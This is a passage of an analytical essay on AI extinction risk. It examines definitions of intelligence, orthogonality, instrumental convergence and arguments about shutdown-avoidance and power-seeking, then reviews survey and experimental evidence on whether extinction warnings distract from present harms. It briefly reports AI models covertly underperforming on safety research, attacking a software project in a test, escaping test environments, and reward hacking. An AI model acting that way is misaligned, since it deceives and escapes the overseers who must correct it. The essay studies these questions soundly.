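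However, competition between governments also drives the race, not just private ownership. If the rogue-agent story is right, public ownership wouldn't make a misaligned superintelligence any safer. It could also make gradual disempowerment worse, since a government that owned the most productive machines would need its citizens less.

Reducing extinction risk and reducing present harms can require opposite policies. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce its power over workers and customers but add competitors to the race to build advanced AI. Making companies publish their models would spread that power more widely but let anyone remove the safeguards. A strict international cap on computing power might slow the race but leave a few approved laboratories with more power. People who hold this view may be right that the two problems have the same cause, but they still have to say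 which comes first when the remedies conflict.

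## What the warning assumes about intelligence and agency

Anyone deciding between breaking up AI companies and limiting the race between them needs some idea of how likely AI is to go rogue. The usual argument for expecting this rests on five assumptions: that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, that an intelligent agent could have almost any values, that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, that AI could improve itself rapidly, and that intelligence gives an agent power over the world. Some versions of the warning depend on all five assumptions, while others depend on only one or two.

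### One number for intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter made the most careful attempt to define intelligence as a single quantity. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. Their formula is:

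$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
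- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\sum$ adds up the results over every environment, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one" wins half the rounds, and no strategy does better. A more intelligent agent would also notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

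Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about 1,000 times as much as one that takes 20. This rewards agents for trying simple explanations first. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, therefore scores lower than a crude program that learns simple patterns anywhere, because chess is a fairly complex environment with little weight and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment.

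The formula scores an agent by its results, regardless of how it gets them. It doesn't account for how much computing power the agent uses, and the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It also doesn't measure whether a goal is worth pursuing, because the environment determines the rewards. An agent that invents a vaccine and one that runs a fraud score the same if their rewards are equal.

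*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out two further problems. An agent's score depends almost completely on the simpler environments, although almost all environments have a complexity above 100. The score also depends on the reference machine (roughly, the programming language) used to measure complexity. If switching languages makes one environment's description 10 bits longer, its weight falls about a thousandfold, so two people using different languages could rank the same agents differently.

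Legg and Hutter therefore showed that people can define intelligence as one number, but not that different abilities have to rise together. An agent could raise its score by improving at some tasks while getting worse at others. Carlsmith assumes less, using "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He accepts that it has many dimensions, but says that the quality of a house does too, and a mansion can still be better than a shack.

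Current models fit that looser picture well. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. Epoch's September data showed the best score rising by about 14 points a year, a rate at which a five-point gain would take roughly four months.

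This is good evidence that companies can keep raising performance across many tasks at once, at least those that people know how to test. It is weaker evidence that intelligence is one thing, since anyone can combine a set of test scores into a single number. A high score is no evidence about a model's goals or how much of the world it can control.

### Bodies, cultures and rankings

Other accounts of intelligence start from living creatures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as a species meets it through its own senses and abilities. A bat and a bee notice different things because they have different bodies and needs. If intelligence is a fit between a creature and its surroundings, it makes little sense to ask whether the bat or the bee has more of it.

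Social accounts of intelligence emphasise what people learn from each other. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues, whom Freire and colleagues also cite, argue that cooperation and cultural learning shaped human thought. Carlsmith concedes that a single human without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. On the social view, many generations built Tokyo using inherited tools and habits, and crediting the power of the individual brain would be a mistake.

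The view that intelligence depends on a body and a shared culture weakens the picture of a lone machine that outwits everybody by thinking harder. It is less reassuring than it seems, because language models absorb much of that culture from human writing, and companies can run many copies that work together. The view is more useful as a reason to expect uneven progress, with AI doing better at mathematics than at nursing.

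In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave looks at what people have used the idea of intelligence to justify. Aristotle argued that people with reason should rule, and that a man who lacked it was "a slave by nature". For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans cared more about piety and inherited rank. Ranking by mental ability returned when republicans wanted rulers chosen for talent and when colonial powers needed to justify conquest.

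Francis Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869) argued that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success. Galton also coined the word "eugenics". The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed his test of 1905 to find children who needed special teaching, but American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking everybody. During the First World War, they tested 1.75 million army recruits. One of these psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races and went on to create the SAT, the American college entrance test. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

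Cave suggests that this history helps explain who worries about superintelligence. Affluent white men have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose if something more intelligent appears. He offers this as a line of enquiry and doesn't test it. It might explain why some people are prone to the fear, but it can't show that the fear is wrong. Aristotle thought intelligent people *deserved* to rule, whereas the warning is that a machine might be able to rule whether or not it deserved to.

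But the history weakens one argument for the warning, that European conquest shows how intelligence wins power. Colonial powers used their technology to conquer other peoples and then cited that technology as proof of their superior minds, and the argument repeats their reasoning. Cave also objects to a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Many people in the eighteenth century would have given as much credit to hard work and thrift.

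### Clever machines with arbitrary goals

Critics often say that the warning projects human ambitions onto software. Nick Bostrom cautions against the same mistake at the start of his best-known paper on the subject, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off women. The artists had assumed that aliens would be attracted to women as they themselves were. Bostrom thinks an AI's motives could be stranger than any alien's, because an alien, like humans, would have evolved.

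Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a machine could have plenty of it and still fail to recognize moral truths.

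This claim is about which minds are possible, not how likely people are to build them. Bostrom also allows exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios that depend on a complete separation of intelligence from values "highly unrealistic". Decision theorists assume this separation by treating what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables. In living things the two evolved together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

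That is a reasonable objection to the sand-counter, but intelligence that comes with values doesn't have to come with kind ones. A mind that grew out of the need to survive would presumably care about surviving, and many people who give the warning fear a machine with that kind of mind.

Language models are a harder case for Bostrom, who expected it to be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values. Engineers instead trained their most capable systems on human writing, and those systems can discuss morality fluently. Orthogonality may still be true of possible minds, but it is a poor guide to the ones companies build. The warning needs the narrower claim that current training methods don't reliably give capable systems the values their makers want.

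There is now some evidence that a highly capable model can fall short of what its makers want in ways they may not notice. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse on some safety research without saying so. The report doesn't show that the model wanted power or even had a stable goal, since a habit from training could look the same from outside. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

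### Different goals, similar means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any system that pursues a goal efficiently will develop certain tendencies. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four: making itself more efficient, protecting its goal from change, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Nobody has to program these in, because each helps with nearly any goal.

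Bostrom named the idea *instrumental convergence*. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives", which suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, which isn't normally called a drive. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the machine having feelings or ambition.

Even a modest goal could have odd results. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would carry on as long as checking had no downside and it had no better use for the resources.

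He adds qualifications that popular versions of the argument often leave out. An agent with strong rivals may find that seizing resources isn't worthwhile. It may also have a reason to change its own goals, for example if others would trade with it only once it cared about keeping promises.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a smaller claim, that switching an agent off before it achieves its goal makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. This is true almost by definition, but it gives the agent only a reason to avoid shutdown, which other reasons can outweigh. The claim also doesn't apply to an agent whose goal is to keep working until somebody tells it to stop.

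### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who give the warning run three claims together:

- **Goal Realization:** Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

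The warning depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that AI systems would pursue goals such as power to a catastrophic degree, but many arguments establish only that power is useful. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone defending the warning has to show that AI systems would lack such scruples almost entirely.

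Warnings that AI will disempower humanity usually assume that it will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that is barely averse to disempowering humanity, or one that wants something else so badly that it would disempower humanity to get it.

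The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The real cases Thorstad discusses are much smaller. In one, designers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

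The conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence because a model can give the right answer and still do the wrong thing. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a model attacked a real software project, even though it often said such attacks would be harmful when asked separately. Thorstad's point about degree holds up better. That attack and the escapes that summer were serious, but they fell far short of disempowering humanity.

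He also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they prove that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in whichever of two rooms it prefers. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six orders. Shutdown gets the top reward in only two of them, so the agent stays on in the other four. With nine rooms, it would stay on in 90% of the orders.

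Thorstad makes three objections:

- **Staying on is different from taking over.** An agent might keep its options open by getting along with people. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering humans could even *remove* options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with.
- **Engineers could reverse the count.** They could replace shutdown with a "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With three Dreamland states and two rooms, Dreamland wins in 60% of the orders. If a sophisticated agent would see through that trick, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour in the original case too.
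- **Training doesn't shuffle values at random.** Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to avoid becoming one.

The example of the old woman weakens the argument most. Training pushes an AI towards some values and away from others, as upbringing does with people. A theorem about every possible set of rewards is therefore weak evidence about the ones that a particular company's methods are likely to produce.

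### The best reply

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) answers an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. He agrees that the existing theorems depend on narrow assumptions, and offers a more general model. The agent in his model faces a tree of choices and chance events, has random preferences among the final outcomes, and picks whatever gives it the best outcome on average. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes.

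Tarsney proves that such an agent is at least as likely as not to choose an option that offers everything the alternative does and more. Free information fits this pattern, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Survival roughly fits it too, if an agent that stays alive could do nothing and get the same result as if it had died.

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, which can leave "more power" without a clear meaning. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

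An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally should choose A, because A is certain to avoid that outcome and B avoids it only 83% of the time. If an agent wants only one outcome, it should choose B, which gives it a 50% chance of that outcome, compared with 33% under A. Nobody can tell which option a random agent would favour without knowing more about how its preferences arise.

Tarsney finds one important exception, for agents that could gain near-absolute power. Such power would let an agent bring about almost anything, including whatever it most wants. Almost any goal would therefore give it reason to seek that power, unless it was already doing very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. Instrumental convergence thus predicts little about AI systems surrounded by strong rivals, and much more about a system with a good chance of winning outright. Tarsney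 adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

This is a good answer to the objection that the theorems prove nothing useful, but it doesn't address the example of the old woman. Tarsney also assigns preferences at random, on the grounds that people don't know what an AI's goals will be. Companies know something about those goals, because they train their systems and can try to instil an aversion to seizing power. The disagreement is about how reliably training can do that, and Tarsney says he is unsure.

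Thorstad shows that the case for catastrophe is unproved, but not that the risk is tiny. His critique bears on two premises in Carlsmith's argument, that safe systems are much harder to build and that some deployed systems will seek power. Halving Carlsmith's original estimates for both would lower his overall estimate of the risk from about 5% to 1.3%, which is still about 100 million expected deaths.

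### Machines that build better machines

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion needs more than AI that can improve AI. Each improvement also has to bring the next one sooner. Suppose the first new generation takes a year to develop, and each generation does research twice as fast as the one before:

- If the next step is no harder, it takes six months, the one after takes three, and the whole series would fit into two years.
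- If each step is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes a year and progress is steady.
- If each step is three times as hard, progress slows down.

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that the record supports the sceptics. He wrote in November 2025 that no system had shown sustained self-improvement and that human researchers had conceived every major design advance since 2023. He also points out that annual research spending rose almost fivefold between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

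The comparison with MMLU is misleading because scores can't exceed 100%. Gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, even if their abilities are growing as fast as ever. The claim about human researchers was a better argument, but events have weakened it.

In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

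Choosing experiments takes judgement as well as technical skill. A shortage of chips is one of the obvious limits on an intelligence explosion, but a system that learns more from each experiment can get further with the same chips. The result fits METR's estimate that AI assistance already adds most of a year's progress to each calendar year.

People set the eight tasks, and the trend covers less than a year. It also doesn't show how fast the problems are getting harder, which we would need to know to tell an explosion from steady progress. Skill at designing experiments is not evidence that a model wants to improve itself or would resist anyone who stopped it.

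Carlsmith does not treat a sudden jump as essential to his argument. Gradual progress would weaken MIRI's version more, since in that version everything depends on the first real test.

### From theorems to power

Recent results in mathematics have settled some old arguments about what AI can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Two weeks later, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, an internal OpenAI model disproved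 the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces.

AI can therefore contribute decisively to problems that the best mathematicians failed to solve for generations. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss superhuman ability as science fiction, at least in mathematics. But mathematics requires no army or supply chain, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. In politics, feedback is much slower and less reliable, and opponents try to make every plan fail. The proofs also provide no evidence about an AI system's goals, since a system could find them with any goals or none.

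A capable AI system can take power, for instance by breaking into computers, or people can give it power because it does a job better than they do. The escapes of summer 2026 were small examples of the first. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption matters most for the second, which depends on managers, voters and officials, who can refuse.

Taking power on a large scale requires overcoming everyone who objects. Bostrom's most dramatic examples concern a *singleton*, a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Without that assumption, his argument for unlimited expansion becomes much less certain.

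If Tarsney is right, the assumptions are not independent, because near-absolute power tempts agents mainly when they have a real chance of getting it. Anything that makes a takeover harder, such as better computer security or several competing systems, would then also make it less attractive to try. Competing systems could still cause harm in other ways, including by working together.

### Machine autonomy and human decisions

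The theorists Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that an AI system includes people as well as software. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites their caution that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the human autonomy behind technological harm. A machine is autonomous when it chooses its next step without a person's approval. People exercise autonomy when they decide whether to build the machine, what to train it for, what to connect it to and whether to keep it running.

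Two recent results in mathematics show why it helps to keep intelligence and agency apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that an internal model had found, with no human input, the core of a new method for a famous logic problem. The model had more autonomy in the second case, but in both cases people had built the model and decided to run it.

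Freire and colleagues suggest the term *agentic tool* for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people determine its objectives, its limits and the conditions of its use. The term is useful because it conveys that the system acts without step-by-step instructions but doesn't imply that it has human motives. It fits a coding assistant well, but it fits the models that left their test environments less well, because nobody had chosen those conditions of use.

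Johnson and Verdicchio's distinction is a good corrective to warnings that describe AI as arriving without anyone choosing it, but it doesn't remove the danger. People chose to release rabbits in Australia, and the rabbits then spread without anyone deciding that they should. Human decisions about AI could similarly matter enormously at the start and much less later if a system became able to resist correction, so the early decisions deserve close attention.

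### If one of the assumptions is wrong

A failed assumption rules out some versions of the warning and leaves others nearly untouched.

| If this turns out to be wrong | The version that suffers most | A version that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is a single quantity | One machine surpasses humans at everything | A system that excels only at hacking or biology causes a catastrophe |
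| Intelligence can serve almost any values | A brilliant machine pursues a pointless goal | People misuse systems that are capable but have not acquired good values |
| Different goals lead to similar means | Almost any misaligned agent seeks power | A particular training process happens to produce a power-seeking agent |
| AI can improve itself rapidly | A takeover comes too suddenly for anyone to respond | People lose control over decades, after failing to act on repeated accidents |
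| Intelligence turns into power | A machine outwits everyone and seizes control | People gradually hand over control for convenience or profit |

MIRI's account is vulnerable in most rows of the table, because it describes a machine that becomes far more capable than people, has the wrong aims and can defeat all resistance. Carlsmith's account is less vulnerable because it doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single measure of intelligence, though it does assume that some systems will seek power and that people will fail to stop them.

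Michael Nielsen's fear of misuse assumes even less about AI. An AI that helps people design a pathogen doesn't need goals of its own, so Thorstad's critique doesn't apply to that danger. The danger depends on whether the design works and whether anyone can contain the disease. Those depend on laboratories, materials and public health as well as intelligence.

The gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues and the accumulative risk described by Kasirzadeh could both happen with AI systems that follow instructions, so evidence that these systems lack ambitions would do little to rule out either scenario.

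## Whether talk of extinction lowers public concern about present harms

According to the distraction hypothesis, people who hear more about extinction care less about biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. Researchers can test this without settling whether an AI would ever seek power. For years, critics of extinction warnings asserted the hypothesis and defenders denied it, mostly without data. There is now decent evidence against a large effect on individuals, but the evidence about newsrooms and governments is much weaker.

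### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. They registered their hypotheses in advance for all three. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

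Three of the four groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential risks, another only about present harms, and another only about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures:

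- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause a problem, or to be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the problem is to happen within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant it would be if it did happen.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that it might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3. These are the main effects of reading the extinction headlines:

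| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
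| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them were false, about three would fall below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

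The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't make present harms seem less serious overall. Six of the seven estimated effects on perceptions of present harms were increases, though only one of those was statistically convincing. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

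### The fall in Study 2

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms. Its p-value was below 0.01 before adjustment and 0.051 after, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 by too little to justify dismissing the result. If Hoes and Gilardi had stopped after Study 2, critics of the warning could fairly have cited it as tentative support.

In Study 3 the same measure rose by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Unlike the earlier study, Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. British readers may have reacted differently, but chance is the simpler explanation.

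Study 3 found no significant effect, but a small fall in concern is still possible. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 is therefore unlikely. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points.

On the impact question, participants rated existential risks about the same as present harms, even though they were told to assume that each had happened. Few people can really think that human extinction would be no more significant than a wave of misinformation. Participants were probably expressing a general feeling about each topic, so it is hard to know what either the fall or the rise means.

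### What five headlines cannot show

Reading five headlines, which takes a minute or two, raised how capable people thought AI was of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If one worry displaces another in proportion, such a small increase would displace very little. By contrast, weeks of coverage followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Repetition could slowly wear down other concerns, or people could lose interest and return to their earlier views. An experiment with a single exposure can't distinguish between these possibilities.

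Participants could also give every danger a high score, but public attention is limited. A front page has room for only a few stories, and most voters base their vote on only a few issues. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank dangers and to support a petition, but their main test of the distraction hypothesis uses ratings, and Study 3 used only ratings.

More importantly, the control group read nothing. In a newspaper, an extinction story may replace a story about biased hiring software. Readers would then learn less about biased hiring even if the extinction story didn't affect their opinions. Experiments on readers can't detect this kind of distraction because it results from editors' choices. Similarly, a legislative committee could run out of time for present harms even if voters remained just as worried about them.

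The paper's title is therefore too broad. Its results support the narrower claim that brief exposure to extinction headlines doesn't make people much less concerned about present harms. That still counts against critics who thought the story was gripping enough to make people forget all other concerns.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Before these experiments, the best evidence came from the first big wave of warnings, from the pause letter of March 2023 to the one-sentence statement that May. Late in 2023, a researcher in AI governance checked whether interest in present harms had fallen. The researcher admitted being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

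Part of the analysis used Google searches and a simple causal model, which in linear form is:

$$H = aX + bA + u, \qquad X = cA + v$$

- $H$ is search interest in a present harm, or in a person or organisation working on such harms.
- $X$ is search interest in extinction from AI.
- $A$ is search interest in AI generally.
- $u$ and $v$ are everything else that affects $H$ and $X$.
- $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the strengths of the effects.

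The distraction hypothesis predicts that $a$ is negative. The model has to include $A$ because a new chatbot can increase searches for every AI topic at once, which would make searches about extinction and bias rise together.

The researcher measured $a$ in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each topic's searches normally vary. It was +0.4 for Emily Bender, +0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and −0.3 for copyright. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The researcher named only copyright as a possible case of distraction, but the estimate for "AI ethics", the topic closest to what the critics had in mind, was also slightly negative, at −0.1 (95% range −0.24 to −0.02).

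These estimates are reliable only if $u$ and $v$ are unrelated, and they probably aren't. A newspaper might commission a series on AI that covers both extinction and bias. Bender became well known partly by attacking the warning, so people may have searched for her because of the warning without becoming more concerned about present harms. The researcher accepted that the model was inaccurate and called the evidence weak.

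The simpler figures support the same conclusion. Searches rose for 11 of the 14 topics after the warnings gained attention. Prominent critics gained followers on Twitter faster than before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three. Timnit Gebru's institute also got a larger annual sum from Ford than it had two years earlier. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of this money may reflect their priorities before the warnings.

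Surveys from the same period are a better guide to public concern than searches. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT came out just before the first of these polls, so the increase can't all be attributed to the warnings. But the polls show no sign that the warnings made people less concerned about the AI around them.

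The researcher came to think the dispute was unimportant, reasoning that people who agreed about the size of the risks would also agree about how much attention each deserved. That is too optimistic, because two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whose suffering matters.

### Which messages make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked instead at what gets people to sign a petition or contact a politician. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

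Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from saying that everything matters. Each message appeared about 3,500 times and scored above zero if people picked it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children did very well too and were the most consistent. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while people were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, and only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24.

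Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. In the mental health theme, a single message about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Better-written messages might have improved extinction's result too. Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

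Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to influence AI policy, and they write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They recommend campaigning on present harms in the hope of getting safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also help prevent a catastrophe. The result suits that strategy, but people who fear extinction are unlikely to have hoped for it.

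The test suggests that the extinction message motivates too few people to be likely to draw attention away from messages that motivate many, which counts against the distraction hypothesis. Campaigners could still cause another kind of distraction by wasting money and airtime on the extinction message.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why the extinction warning is weak. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody had directly tested these explanations on AI. An apparent exception is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They attribute its effect to the fact that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If that is right, the warning about AI should have become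 more persuasive in the summer of 2026, when models broke into real companies.

### Opinion before and after Coxon's resignation

Around the start of June, many American voters thought AI might end humanity but gave it little political weight. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not put AI in their top two, so it can't have displaced much else from their priorities.

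Present harms worried far more people than extinction did. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41% were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 84% for misinformation, 83% for privacy and 79% for children's development. YouGov's earlier polls on AI, during 2025, gave mixed evidence on whether such worries rise together. Concern about extinction rose, and slightly more people became very concerned about other effects of AI, but fewer expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry.

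That last result fits the distraction hypothesis, but the same pattern is hard to find in 2026. In June, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who had become more sceptical about its effect on jobs.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought AI leaders who gave such warnings meant them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

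Later that month, 73% said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The gap between this figure and YouGov's 41% doesn't show that concern rose, because it is easier to agree that AI *could* threaten survival than that it *will* end the human race. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since some people use it for a danger they think likely and others for one that would be terrible however unlikely it is.

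Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids some of these problems. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Fear of extinction therefore grew unevenly, even though the dramatic events of 2026 were visible to everyone.

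Quinnipiac's polls are the closest thing to a before-and-after measure of concern about present harms. At the end of September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. If the many extinction stories had distracted people from everyday harms, this figure should have fallen. However, the two polls were six months apart, and in that time the escapes and the spread of AI at work could have raised concern about daily life while the warning lowered it, leaving the total roughly where it was.

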